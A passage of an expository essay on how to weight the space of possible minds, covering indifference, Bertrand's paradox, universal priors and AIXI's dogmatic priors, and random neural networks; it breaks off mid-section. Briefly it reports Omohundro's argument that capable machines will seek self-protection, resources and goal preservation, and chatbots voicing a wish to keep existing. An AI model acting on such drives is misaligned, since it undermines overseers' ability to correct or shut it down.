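# Measures on the Space of Possible Minds, and Whether Learning Systems Converge on Concepts and Values

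## Possible minds, spaces and measures

The space of possible minds, or mind-space, is the set of all minds that could exist. It includes human and animal minds, minds that evolution could have produced but didn't, extraterrestrial minds if there are any, and every artificial mind that someone could build. Philosophers, computer scientists and biologists use the idea to ask how varied minds can be and where human minds fall among them. Strictly speaking, there are many mind-spaces, because the set is well defined only once someone has specified how to describe a mind and when two descriptions refer to the same mind.

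Two claims about mind-space come up often. One is that most possible minds are alien. In *The Universe of Minds*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2014) expects the study of mind-space to bring out the "inhumanity of most possible minds". The other is that any capable mind will share our concepts, since there is one world to understand and perhaps only a limited number of good ways to divide it into categories.

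Whether most possible minds are alien depends on how we weight them. Canada, for example, is mostly wilderness by land area, but most of its people live in towns. The second claim, that any capable mind would arrive at our concepts, needs no weighting, but a single capable mind without those concepts would refute it, even one that nobody will ever build. The version worth arguing over is that capable minds tend to arrive at our concepts, and "tend" again requires a weighting. This version also requires a test of when two minds share a concept, and evidence that the similarity has some source other than a common cause, meaning a shared ancestor, dataset, architecture or designer.

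### Where the idea comes from

In his 1984 essay "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds", the British philosopher Aaron Sloman called for a map of that space. As Yampolskiy recounts, Sloman wanted researchers to examine the similarities and differences among behaving systems instead of dividing the universe into things with minds and things without. They would first survey what different systems can do, and then ask what kind of virtual machine (a machine described by its software rather than its hardware) would explain those abilities. He proposed distinguishing systems by, among other things, whether they process serially or in parallel, whether they can model others, and whether they have motives about their own motives.

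Sloman (1996), in *What sort of architecture is required for a human-like agent?*, paired this space of designs with a space of niches. A niche is a set of requirements and constraints that a design has to meet. Several designs can suit one niche, each with its own trade-offs, and he took the diversity of life on Earth as evidence that no single design is best. He also expected both spaces to have sharp breaks. A system can become faster gradually, but there is a jump from a purely reactive system, which responds as soon as a trigger fires, to one that constructs and compares possible actions before taking any. Some changes of design happen within one life, as when frogspawn becomes a frog, while others need many generations or re-engineering. Sloman suspected that no change of surroundings could turn a frog's egg into a giraffe. His argument counts against the idea that all capable minds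 must have the same architecture, but it leaves open whether different architectures in the same niche end up with the same concepts.

In a 2008 chapter that Yampolskiy quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of AI, described the space of possible minds as a map. A tiny circle in one corner holds all humans, a larger but still tiny circle holds all biological life, and the rest of the map is minds in general. The map sits within a wider space of optimisation processes, which includes natural selection, a process that produces complex machinery but is not a mind. The description gives no scale, so readers cannot infer from the size of a circle what share of possible minds it holds.

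Murray Shanahan, a cognitive roboticist at Imperial College London and DeepMind, took up Sloman's phrase for a different purpose. In *The Space of Possible Minds* (2018), he asked how consciousness is distributed through the space. He thought that features found together in humans might occur separately in other beings, so a machine might be aware of its surroundings but have no emotions or capacity to suffer. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), he considered "conscious exotica", conscious beings extremely unlike any life on Earth. Chatbots built on large language models are exotic in his sense, though he does not conclude that they are conscious. They talk much as people do, but the models learn language from a mass of text, whereas people learn it by living among other speakers in a shared world. In a later paper, summarised in Closer To Truth's *Shanahan's Embodied Insights from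 Disembodied Minds*, he placed such systems in an "under-explored portion" of the space. How "alien" a chatbot seems depends on what is compared, since it converses much as we do but is built very differently.

### What counts as one mind

Yampolskiy starts by supposing that a mind is a program that behaves intelligently when run. Every program is a finite string of binary digits, and every such string is a number, so the possible minds form a countable set, meaning that one could in principle list them in order. He also argues that there are infinitely many. One could copy a mind whose favourite number is N, change the favourite to N + 1, and repeat. One could also keep the mind's knowledge the same and make the program pause after each step of computation, for one nanosecond in the first version, two in the second, and so on.

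Suppose two programs run the same trained neural network, but the first pauses for one nanosecond at each step and the second pauses for two. The number of minds here depends on what one means by "a mind".

| What a point in mind-space stands for | Number of minds |
|---|---|
| A program | Two, because the code differs |
| A setting of network weights | One, because both use the same weights |
| A pattern of behaviour | One if only the answers count, two if timing counts |
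| A functional organisation (which parts do which jobs) | One, because the division of labour is the same |
| A stream of experience | Unclear, even supposing that there is any experience |

Yampolskiy points out that speed can matter, because a faster mind would dominate a slower one in a shared environment. But a nanosecond's difference hardly matters to whether minds share concepts, so describing minds by their programs is too fine-grained for that question. Describing them by behaviour may be too coarse, since two systems can act alike in every situation so far and still have different goals. Describing them by experience is harder still because, on the view Shanahan draws from Wittgenstein, there may be no hidden fact that settles whether an unfamiliar system is conscious.

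The choice matters especially for the first claim. Yampolskiy compares the roughly 100 billion humans who have ever lived with an infinity of possible minds and finds the human portion trivially small. But he also accepts that software could simulate a human mind accurately, and the trick with the pauses works on a simulated human too, so possible human-like minds, counted as programs, are also infinite. If we compare possible humans, rather than actual ones, with possible minds, both sets are infinite and counting their members no longer gives a ratio.

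Language models raise the opposite difficulty, of many candidate minds in one machine. Shanahan describes a chatbot as playing every character consistent with the conversation so far, because the model picks each next word partly by chance. Rerunning the conversation from an earlier point may produce a different character. The number of minds therefore depends on whether we identify minds with weights, which gives one, or with characters, which gives many.

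### Distance and weight

A set is a collection with definite members. A metric gives the distance d(x, y) between any two members. The distance is zero only when x and y are the same, it is equal in both directions, and going through a third member never shortens it: d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z). A measure gives each region of the set a non-negative size. If regions A and B do not overlap, their sizes add, so μ(A or B) = μ(A) + μ(B). The full definition extends this rule to infinite sequences of non-overlapping regions. A probability measure is a measure that gives the whole set size 1.

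A metric can determine which programs are alien, but not how common they are. For example, three game-playing programs might look 1, 2 and 20 moves ahead. If the distance between two programs is the difference in moves, and a program is alien when it lies more than 10 from the first, only the third is alien. With equal weights, a third of the programs are alien. If they are instead weighted by copies in use, and out of a hundred copies one is of the first program, one of the second and 98 of the third, the alien share is 98 per cent, although the distances are the same.

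A metric can suggest a measure, because length on a line can serve as size, but the result depends on the scale. If the number of moves a program looks ahead varies continuously from 1 to 100, programs that look more than 10 moves ahead take up 90 of the 99 units of length on a linear scale, or about 91 per cent. On a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase covers the same length, they take up half. Neither scale is wrong, and choosing one still gives no reason to think that length matches how often such programs occur.

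Attempts to chart real minds run into this problem. *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) has separate charts for living systems without neurons, for systems with neurons together with artificial agents, and for people working with AI. The first has axes for spatial, computational and developmental complexity, and its entries range from bacteria and slime moulds to organoids (miniature organs grown in a laboratory) and small robots made of living cells. Known systems cluster, and large regions between the clusters are empty. But positions on this chart are only relative, and Solé and colleagues call the space "not metric". Stretching or compressing parts of an axis could make a large void small without changing the order of the entries. It would not change the fact that nobody has found or built a system with certain combinations of traits.

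Solé and colleagues do not treat those combinations as impossible. They attribute the gaps to accidents of evolution, energy requirements, ecological function, and researchers' preference for familiar materials and timescales. If they are right, the clusters are evidence about the processes that produced the systems charted so far, but much weaker evidence about what could exist.

The sentence "most possible minds are alien" is therefore incomplete without a metric for "alien", a cut-off distance, and a measure for "most". Yampolskiy leaves the measure, the probability distribution of minds across the space, for a future science to work out, so his remark about inhumanity is a forecast. The simplest choice, weighting every mind equally, fails on an infinite list because equal positive weights can't add up to 1.

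### Training, representation and value

Most current evidence on the second claim comes from artificial neural networks. A network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable numbers, called weights, which usually start at random values. To train the network, a program feeds it an example and computes an error, L, by comparing the output with a target. The program then uses calculus to find which direction to move each weight to reduce the error, and moves every weight a little that way. In symbols, w becomes w − η∇L(w), where w is the list of weights, ∇L(w) is the list of slopes of L with respect to each weight, and η is a small step size. The program repeats this cycle over many examples.

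Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a huge body of text. Shanahan describes a second step, in which they train the model further to follow instructions and take account of human raters' feedback. The two steps are usually called pretraining and post-training. Their order matters for questions about values, because a trait could come from the pretraining text, from post-training, or from both.

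When a trained network processes an input, the pattern of activity across its internal units is its representation of that input. The pattern is a list of numbers, so researchers can treat it as a point and measure its distance from other points. Two photographs of dogs might lie close together, with a photograph of a lorry further away. Researchers can do the same with brain recordings, which lets them compare systems made of different materials. A concept is more than a representation because it includes the capacity to sort and reason about cases, including new ones. Two systems might encode dogs in similar patterns yet differ in what they can work out about a dog that is new to them.

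A final value is something that a system pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental value is something that it pursues because it helps with something else. A woman who saves for a boat because she loves sailing values the money instrumentally. This distinction helps reconcile two positions that Yampolskiy reports. Steve Omohundro, borrowing from microeconomics, argued that intelligent machines will want to improve themselves, acquire resources, protect themselves and keep their goals intact. Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that a system can combine any level of intelligence with any goals. The aims that Omohundro lists are useful for almost any purpose, so machines could share all of them and still have completely different final values. Evidence that systems converge on instrumental values is therefore not, by itself, evidence that they converge on final ones.

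A system's own statements also do not settle what it values. A chatbot may say it wants to go on existing, but Shanahan regards this as role play by an agent with no body, personal history or autobiographical memory. He allows that the difference between playing a part and having a self could shrink in longer-lived systems with lasting memories.

### Where real processes put their weight

Evolution and training each lead to some regions of mind-space more often than to others. In *The space of minds*, the AI researcher Karpathy treats their different pressures as the main difference between animals and language models. Natural selection favoured embodied creatures that keep themselves alive, compete for status and read one another's intentions. Language models first learn to imitate human text, and are then shaped by rewards for solving set problems and by tests of what users like. His account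 is an informed sketch without measurements. He also notes that the distinction is blurred, because language models have absorbed what humans made and so remain rooted in the older kind of intelligence. If a language model sorts the world as people do, the first explanation to rule out is that it learned to do so from human writing.

Running one training recipe a thousand times from different random weights gives an estimate of that recipe's probability measure on mind-space: the share of runs that end in each region. Convergence means that separate processes, with different starting points and no copying, have measures that put most of their weight in the same region. The weaker form of the second opening claim can therefore be true together with the first. Alien minds might fill nearly all of mind-space under some measure over programs, while the processes that actually produce capable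 minds hardly ever lead to them.

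## Weighting minds equally or by simplicity

People who say that most possible minds are alien usually mean most of the minds that could exist, whether or not training, evolution or anything else would ever produce them. Their claim therefore needs a measure that we can choose before knowing how minds arise. Of the two serious candidates, one gives every mind the same weight and the other gives more weight to minds with shorter descriptions.

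### The principle of indifference

Equal weighting rests on the principle of indifference, which the economist John Maynard Keynes named. Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, quotes Keynes's version, which says that if we know of no reason to favour one of several alternatives, they are all equally probable relative to what we know. The philosopher Michael Huemer, in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, thinks this is close to true by definition. If a probability measures how much reason we have to believe something, and we have no more reason to believe A than B or B than A, then A and B must have the same probability.

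Equal weighting gives each of n possibilities a weight of 1/n. For a quantity that varies continuously, *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) spreads the weight evenly over the range, so intervals of equal length get equal weight. It also notes two recurring difficulties: the weights may depend on how we group the possibilities and on which scale we use to measure the quantity.

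Huemer illustrates regrouping with a playing card in someone's pocket. There are 52 cards, so the chance that it is the four of clubs is 1/52. But we could also give a third each to the card being a three, a four or something else, then split the four's third equally between clubs and the other suits, which makes the chance 1/6. Hardly anyone finds the second calculation as natural as the first, because a pack already comes divided into cards. Mind-space has no such division, as the example of the two programs with different pauses showed.

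Joseph Bertrand, a French mathematician, found in 1888 a case where no division is obviously the natural one. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the rim, and then draw a chord at random. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle? Drory sets out Bertrand's three answers:

- Fix one end of the chord at a corner of the triangle and give equal weight to every angle. The chord is longer when it passes through the triangle, which happens for a third of the angles, so the answer is 1/3.
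- Give equal weight to every distance between the circle's centre and the chord's midpoint. The chord is longer when that distance is less than half the radius, so the answer is 1/2.
- Give equal weight to every position of the midpoint within the circle. The good positions fill a smaller circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area, so the answer is 1/4.

*The Principles of Probability* (2025) denies that this is a paradox. It argues that indifference requires only that the probabilities stay the same when we rotate the circle, and proves that every answer from 0 to 1 is compatible with that requirement. The principle therefore narrows the choice of distributions but doesn't always settle on one. This reading removes the contradiction, but it doesn't help support the claim that *most* possible minds are alien, which needs a probability above one half.

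The same thing happens with a trait of minds. Many designs for artificial agents include a discount factor, g, which sets how quickly a reward loses value with delay. A reward t steps away counts g^t times as much as one now. These weights add up to H = 1 + g + g² + … = 1/(1 − g), and we can treat H as the agent's planning horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter to it. If g can be anything from 0 to 0.99, then H runs from 1 to 100, and each value of g corresponds to exactly one value of H.

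The share of these agents with a horizon above 10 depends on how we weight them. The horizon exceeds 10 when g exceeds 0.9, so equal weight over g gives a share of (0.99 − 0.9)/0.99, or 9.1 per cent. Equal weight over H gives (100 − 10)/(100 − 1), or 90.9 per cent. We could also weight each doubling of the horizon equally, which means equal weight over its logarithm.

| What gets equal weight | Share of agents with a horizon above 10 | Median horizon |
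|---|---|---|
| The discount factor, g | 9.1% | About 2 steps |
| The logarithm of H | 50% | 10 steps |
| The horizon, H | 90.9% | 50.5 steps |

The agents are the same in every row. Equal weight over g puts most of the weight on short horizons, because the lower half of g's range only takes the horizon from 1 step to about 2. If we decided that agents with a horizon above 10 were alien, we could use the principle of indifference to justify reporting either that one agent in eleven is alien or that ten in eleven are.

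In Huemer's everyday example, Sue drives 100 miles in between one and two hours, so her average speed is between 50 and 100 miles an hour. The chance that she took less than an hour and a half is 1/2 if we weight times equally, but 2/3 if we weight speeds equally. Huemer concedes that time and speed seem equally natural here. A mind has many measurable traits, and for each one we would have to choose a scale on which to apply equal weights.

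### Infinite lists and infinite dimensions

If minds are programs, no rescaling can make equal weights add up to 1, because there are infinitely many programs. Any positive weight, however small, gives too large a total. At one in a million each, the first two million programs already have a total weight of 2. If every program has zero weight, the total is zero.

One way around this is to find the share of alien minds among the first n on the list and see what it approaches as n grows. Yampolskiy describes a procedure that would generate such a list by going through the whole numbers in order, treating each as a program, and keeping the ones that encode minds. But the limiting share depends on the order. If familiar and alien minds alternate, half are alien. If we rearrange the same minds so that two alien ones follow each familiar one, two thirds are alien. The rearranged list still includes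 every mind, because there are infinitely many of each kind. The numerical order of programs depends on the programming language, and a different language would put them in a different order.

The procedure must also identify which programs are minds. Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, rules out any general method for deciding whether an arbitrary program has a given non-trivial behaviour. Yampolskiy suggests putting a time limit on the check. That makes the procedure workable, but it would exclude some slow minds, so the time limit would also affect the share.

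Capping the length of programs at n binary digits makes the list finite. But each extra digit doubles the number of strings, so just over half of all strings within the cap have exactly n digits. Equal weighting therefore puts most of the weight on the longest programs, and changing the cap might change the answer.

Other descriptions of minds use continuous quantities instead of lists. A network with a million weights is a point in a space of a million dimensions. Volume is well defined there, although the total is infinite unless we limit how large the weights can be. But describing a mind by how strongly it would respond to each of infinitely many situations, or how much it values each of infinitely many outcomes, takes infinitely many coordinates, and nothing like ordinary volume exists in such a space.

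The reason is that ordinary volume stays the same when we slide a shape from one place to another. A ball of radius 1 has room for a small ball of radius 1/4 on each axis, centred halfway out from the large ball's centre. The centres of the small balls are about 0.71 apart, so they don't overlap. Because there are infinitely many axes, the large ball contains infinitely many small balls, all with the same volume. If that volume is positive, the large ball's volume is infinite. If it is zero, the whole space has zero volume in the usual spaces of this kind, because a sequence of such balls can cover everything. Mathematicians do use probability measures on these spaces, including versions of the bell curve, but each of them favours some places over others.

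### Two repairs: symmetry and explanation

Shackel argues in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* that there are exactly two strategies for resolving the chord problem. One is to distinguish several questions behind the phrase "at random", each with its own answer. The other, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes took, is to hold that there is a single question with a single answer. Bertrand's question doesn't specify the circle's orientation, size or position, so Jaynes required the answer to stay the same when any of these changes.

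In Drory's account of the derivation, r is the distance from the centre of the circle to the chord's midpoint. If orientation doesn't matter, the probability density of midpoints depends only on r. If size doesn't matter either, the density must be proportional to r^(q−2) for some positive number q. The chance that the midpoint lies within half a radius of the centre is then (1/2)^q, which could still be anything between 0 and 1. Jaynes fixed q by requiring that position not matter either. He imagined throwing long straws at a circle on the floor. Sliding the circle under a fallen straw gives a new chord with a new midpoint, and the distribution of midpoints stays the same only if q = 1. The answer is then 1/2, which matches the result of Jaynes's own experiment with straws.

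But Drory shows that the earlier answer depended more on throwing straws than on the symmetries. Suppose we throw a dart to pick the midpoint and then draw the one chord centred on it. If we now slide the circle, the midpoint stays put and the chord changes. The same requirement about position then gives q = 2 and an answer of 1/4. If we instead spin a needle twice, once to choose a point on the rim and once to choose the chord's direction from there, the same symmetries lead to 1/3. The procedure for choosing a chord determines what the symmetry means mathematically, so we can't use symmetry to choose the procedure.

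For planning horizons, the natural symmetry is a change in the unit of time. If it shouldn't matter whether we count in seconds or minutes, each doubling of the horizon should get equal weight, as in the middle row of the table. But an agent discounts once per step, and the length of a step may be a real feature of the agent rather than a choice of unit. In that case, the symmetry doesn't apply. For programs, the obvious symmetry is relabelling. If relabelling must not make a difference, all programs must have equal weight, which is impossible on an infinite list.

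*Solving the Hard Problem of Bertrand's Paradox* (2014) defends the principle of indifference in another way. It finds that the principle gives a unique answer once the question is unambiguous and we apply the principle at the level where the randomising occurs. This is sensible for straws and darts, but applying it to minds requires a randomising process, which equal weighting was meant to do without.

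To repair the principle of indifference, Huemer applies it to whatever is most basic in the order of explanation. On his account, causes are more basic than their effects, earlier states than later ones, and parts than wholes. Smithson's *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism* describes one of Huemer's examples, in which someone draws a red, blue or green marble from a bag and makes sure a lamp is on if the marble is red and off otherwise. Weighting on and off equally gives the lamp a 1/2 chance of being on, while weighting the three colours equally gives it a 1/3 chance. Huemer chooses 1/3 because the draw explains the state of the lamp.

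The other example is about a mind. Someone has created a conscious brain and put it in one of 4 million possible physical states, of which 100,000 are painful, 50,000 are pleasant and the rest are neutral or in between. If we give equal weight to pain, pleasure and neutrality, the probability that the brain is in pain is 1/3. Huemer gives equal weight to the 4 million physical states instead, because feelings depend on them, and gets 2.5 per cent.

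This is a better rule than plain indifference, since it gives a reason for preferring one division to another. But the states in the example are functional states of the brain, which depend on arrangements of molecules. Suppose each painful state could arise from ten times as many molecular arrangements as any other state. Weighting the arrangements equally would then give a million painful cases out of 4.9 million, or about 20 per cent. Huemer's rule requires us to keep moving to lower levels, and the percentage can change at each one.

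The rule also sometimes gives no clear answer. Smithson mentions a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. Equal weight over side length makes the chance of a side under six inches 1/2, and equal weight over the area of a face makes it 1/4. He finds it unclear how Huemer's rule would choose between them, because neither quantity obviously explains the other. The same problem arises for discount factors and horizons, where the choice depends on how the agent came about. If an engineer set the discount factor g, then g is basic, but if natural selection favoured animals that planned for about a season, the horizon H is the better candidate.

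Smithson's main objection concerns what we can learn from cases. Suppose we examine minds one at a time and the first 98 are all alien. If we began with equal weight on every possible sequence of alien and familiar minds, the chance that the next one is alien is still 1/2, and we have learned nothing from the 98 cases. If we began with equal weight on every possible proportion of alien minds, the chance is 99/100. Huemer prefers the second answer, which lets us learn, because he thinks an underlying chance explains the sequence, and equal weight on every possible value of that chance also gives 99/100.

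Smithson replies that this assumes a chance that stays fixed. Huemer allows that it may not be, and shows that enough cases will still count in favour of learning. But Smithson then adds a hypothesis on which the chance is fixed for all the cases so far and drops to zero for the next. This hypothesis fits the past cases just as well. He concludes that even at the most basic level we have to decide how to divide up the possibilities, and that Huemer's rule doesn't settle how.

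### Weighting by length of program

Simplicity weighting gives minds unequal weights, based on how simple they are. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits (binary digits) of the shortest program that outputs x. A string of a million zeros has a very short program, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has none much shorter than the record itself. Yampolskiy suggests using K to compare the complexity of the strings that encode minds, and he calls a mind "elegant" if its string compresses well. He doesn't use K to say how common a mind's design is.

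To get a weight out of it, we need the universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964:

m(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p that output x.

We can picture this as feeding a computer the results of fair coin tosses. The tosses spell out a program of length L with probability 2^(−L), so m(x) is the chance that the computer outputs x and stops. For the probabilities to add up properly, no complete program can be the beginning of another. The total is less than 1 because some programs never finish. m(x) is always within a constant factor of 2^(−K(x)), which is the contribution from the shortest program that outputs x.

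Weighting outputs by simplicity can result from weighting inputs equally. *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (Müller, 2010) considers computers that ignore any bits left over after a complete program. If we run such a computer on every possible input of n bits and count each input equally, the share of inputs that produce x approaches m(x) as n grows. Short programs leave more bits over, so they appear at the start of more inputs and give their outputs more weight. A 10-bit program begins one input in 1,024, while a 20-bit program begins about one in a million.

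The universal prior also limits the total weight of Yampolskiy's endless delayed versions of a single mind. A program has to specify the length of its pause, and most large numbers take many bits to specify, so all the delayed versions together weigh no more than a fixed multiple of the original. However, no general method can compute K or m. If we find a program that outputs a mind, the mind's complexity is at most that program's length, but in general we can't show that no shorter program exists.

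### What the choice of machine can do

The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. The definitions of K and m therefore need a reference machine, which has to be universal, meaning that it can imitate any other computer when given a suitable translator. The invariance theorem limits how much the choice matters. For any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

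K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c.

To prove this, let c be the length of a translator that makes U behave like V. Putting the translator in front of V's shortest program for x gives a program that outputs x on U, so U's shortest program for x is at most c longer than V's. The same argument works in the other direction, with its own constant.

A constant number of bits can be a tiny part of a long program and still change the weights enormously, because relative weights depend on differences in length. Suppose that minds A and B each need 1,000 bits on one machine, so they weigh about the same. Another machine has a built-in component that saves B 100 bits, roughly the space needed to store a dozen typed characters, and doesn't help A. On that machine, B weighs 2^100 times as much as A, or about 10^30. The ratio would change by the same factor if both minds needed a billion bits, even though the saving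 would then be a negligible part of their length.

In a more drastic example from Müller, s is the result of a million coin tosses. On an ordinary machine, the weight of s is about 2^(−1,000,000). But we can build another machine that outputs s when its input is the single digit 0, and that passes everything after an initial 1 to the ordinary machine. The new machine is still universal, because it can run any program by adding one bit to it, but it gives s more than half of the total weight. This works whatever s encodes, so a suitably built machine could give any single human or alien mind more than half of the weight in mind-space.

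For prediction, the dependence on the machine is often tolerable. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, explain that when the universal prior is used to predict a computable sequence, changing the machine changes the number of errors only by a constant. As data accumulate, they outweigh poorly chosen starting weights. But a claim about most possible minds is a claim about the starting weights themselves, so there are no data to correct them.

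Müller tried to remove the dependence on the choice of machine. His rigged machine can imitate the ordinary one with a single extra digit, while the ordinary machine needs all of s to imitate the rigged one. So perhaps unnatural machines are hard to imitate. He imagined a random walk through the universal machines in which coin tosses select the machine that the current one imitates next. If the walk settled into stable long-run frequencies, they would serve as natural weights, and averaging m over the machines with those weights would give a prior that didn't depend on any one machine.

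The walk never settles into stable frequencies. Müller constructed an endless chain of machines, each overwhelmingly likely to lead to the next, and a walk that enters at the start has at least a 28 per cent chance of staying on the chain for ever. Some restricted families of machines do have stable frequencies, but none is uniquely natural, because renaming all of a family's outputs by some computable rule gives another family that works just as well.

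Renaming matters because every description uses some code. Müller gives the example of a box of gas, whose state we could write down with the positions before or after the velocities, in any of several number formats. Each code gives a somewhat different complexity, and the same is true of a list of network weights or brain connections. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will fail for this reason. He proves the theorems about random walks but argues for this broader conclusion by analogy. Leike and Hutter, writing five years later, reported no counterexample.

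Leike and Hutter examined how a bad choice of reference machine affects AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had proposed as a model of ideal intelligence. AIXI starts with a universal prior over all computable environments, updates it on experience, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Suppose we want AIXI to follow some rule, such as always doing nothing. We imagine an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the rule but gives no further reward once the agent breaks it. We then choose a reference machine on which this environment has a very short program. AIXI now expects to lose all future reward if it breaks the rule. It follows the rule as long as its expected reward from doing so stays above a small threshold, and because it never breaks the rule, it never learns that its rewards would have continued.

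Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior, and it needs only a small bias. For a threshold of one thousandth of the maximum reward, every program from the original machine needs to be only 10 bits longer on the new one. In another of their constructions, every possible way of acting is optimal for an agent with a fixed lifetime. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a prior that stops a computable version of AIXI from acting at all.

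The choice of machine affects which minds count as capable, as well as how much weight each mind has. Hutter and Shane Legg, a machine-learning researcher, defined intelligence as the reward an agent earns across all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. Yampolskiy relies on Legg's definition when he says what a mind is. Leike and Hutter prove that with one choice of machine, AIXI scores close to zero on this measure, and that with another, an agent that does nothing scores almost as high as any agent can.

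Agents can partly overcome a bad prior by exploring. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats the finding that such a prior can keep AIXI from ever learning to act optimally, and points to exploration as the remedy. In one method, Thompson sampling, the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts on it for a while, so it eventually tries the forbidden action. Someone choosing a measure on mind-space can't explore this way, because the only minds available to examine are those that some process has already produced.

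### The mind or the world around it

Even with the machine settled, it isn't clear what the shortest program for a mind would describe. It might list the mind's parts and connections directly. It might instead compute a whole world from simple laws, and then give the place and time at which the mind occurs and a rule for reading it off. In symbols,

K(mind) ≤ K(world) + K(address) + c,

where c covers the rule for reading the mind off.

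Suppose, with invented figures, that listing a human brain directly takes 10^15 bits, while the laws and starting conditions of its world take 10,000. An address that picks out one location among 10^150 takes about 500 bits. A program that computes the world and then locates the brain is then shorter than the direct listing by a factor of tens of billions, unless the rule for reading off the mind is itself enormous. But if the laws leave a lot to chance, the program also has to record the outcomes that led to this particular brain, which could use up the saving. Similarly, the code for training a network and the random starting values may be far shorter than the list of its weights, but the program must also supply the training data. For a language model, the shortest way to supply human writing might be to compute a world with humans in it.

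Yampolskiy's procedure for generating minds is a short program that lists every mind, but picking out one mind also requires its position on the list, which generally takes about as many bits to write down as the mind's own code. Specifying a world and the mind's location in it saves bits only if the world produces minds of this sort often or in places that are easy to specify. A kind of mind that turns up at one location in a thousand needs an address of about 10 bits, and one that turns up at one in a million needs about 20.

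Whether simplicity weighting makes most minds alien depends on which sort of program dominates, and no one can calculate that. If direct descriptions of minds dominate, the weight goes to the shortest programs that qualify as capable. Yampolskiy notes that a mind with unlimited computing power could solve any problem by brute force, and a brute-force search is a short program. K ignores running time, so the search would keep its high weight however long it took. Capable minds weighted in this way would mostly be very unlike us. If programs that compute worlds dominate, the weight goes to minds that simple worlds produce often, which might include animals and the things that animals build.

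We could try to settle the matter by penalizing long running times. Leonid Levin proposed a version of complexity that adds the logarithm of the number of steps to the length of the program. But a computation of 10^120 steps then adds only about 400 bits, so computing a world would still add little complexity. A larger penalty would rule worlds out, but we would need a reason for making it that large.

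### The case for reasonable priors

A defender of simplicity can accept all of this and still hold that some priors are better than others. Müller thinks that 2^(−1,000,000) is clearly a better weight for his random string than one half, though he found no way to make that judgement precise. Leike and Hutter describe the machines behind their bad priors as unnatural, and hope that these cases will guide the search for natural machines. One of the unnatural machines has no program shorter than the agent's lifetime, and nobody would build a general-purpose computer that way.

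*The Simplicity of Physical Laws* (2022) makes a similar case for scientific reasoning. We can't derive a preference for simple laws from logic or discover it by experiment. The paper justifies the preference by reflective equilibrium, which means adjusting general principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together. On this view, the preference is one of the foundations we need to learn anything, and the lack of a deeper proof is no reason to drop it.

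To put the defence in numbers, suppose we accept a family of reasonable machines, any two of which can imitate each other with a translator of at most 10,000 bits. If mind A's shortest program is a million bits shorter than mind B's on one of these machines, it is at least 980,000 bits shorter on all of them, because the translators can shift each length by no more than 10,000 bits. We could then say that A outweighs B without choosing a machine. A claim about most capable minds would need a similar gap between familiar and alien minds, and nobody has shown that either kind is simpler by such a margin.

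It is also difficult to apply a preference for simple laws to minds. That preference helps us decide which account of our one world is true, but "most possible minds are alien" isn't a rival account of our world. Someone can find simple laws more credible without thinking that simple minds are more numerous. We can connect the two by asking which minds simple laws tend to produce, but the weights then come from evolution, engineering and whatever else makes minds. Researchers have reported a bias towards simple outcomes in both trained networks and evolution, which would let such a measure include simplicity on the basis of observation instead of assumption.

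## Weighting minds by the process that produces them

A process measure weights each mind by how often a given process produces it, so we don't choose the weights directly. To define the process, we specify a distribution over starting points, a rule for how each one changes, and an environment in which it changes. For a neural network, these are random initial parameters, a training algorithm, and a dataset. For animals, they are ancestral genomes, mutation and selection, and a habitat.

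### Carrying a measure from causes to results

In mathematical terms, the process measure is a pushforward. Suppose μ is a measure on the starting points, and M is the map that takes each starting point to its result. The weight of a region B of results is then the weight of all the starting points that M sends there:

ν(B) = μ({x : M(x) is in B}).

If μ is a probability measure, ν is too, so its weights add up to 1 even when infinitely many results are possible. The pushforward also removes the dependence on scale. If an engineer draws an agent's discount factor uniformly between 0 and 0.99, then 9.1 per cent of her agents have a planning horizon above 10 steps. This figure is the same whether we describe the agents by discount factor or by horizon, because each agent keeps its weight when we relabel it.

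A single artificial neuron is enough to show how the results can get very unequal weights. Suppose it has two inputs, each 0 or 1. It multiplies each input by its own weight, adds the two products and a constant, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. If the two weights and the constant can each be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 settings. The inputs have four possible combinations, so there are 2^4 = 16 conceivable rules for assigning an output to each combination.

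| Behaviour of the neuron | Settings that produce it | Share of the 27 settings |
|---|---|---|
| Always outputs 0 | 12 | 44% |
| Always outputs 1 | 4 | 15% |
| Each of 11 other rules, such as "1 only if both inputs are 1" | 1 | 4% |
| Each of the 3 remaining rules | 0 | 0% |

Weighting the 16 rules equally would give each about 6 per cent, but weighting the settings equally gives "always 0" seven times as much. When the constant is −1, for example, the total can exceed zero only if both weights are 1, so eight of the nine pairs of weights produce "always 0".

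We can add an environment by requiring the neuron to output 1 when both inputs are 1. Ten of the 27 settings pass this test. Four of them always output 1, and the other six follow six different rules. A setting picked at random from the ten therefore has a 40 per cent chance of always outputting 1. Drawing settings at random and keeping those that fit the data is a simple form of Bayesian sampling. A training algorithm could also end at one of the ten settings, but it may not reach them equally often.

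### Random networks prefer simple functions

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, did this kind of count for a larger network. Their parameter-function map takes each setting of the weights to the function the network computes. The network had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units each and one binary output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so we can write each function as a string of 128 outputs, and there are 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10^38) possible functions. They checked that the network could express almost all of these functions. They then drew random weights up to ten billion times, without training the network, and counted the functions that came up.

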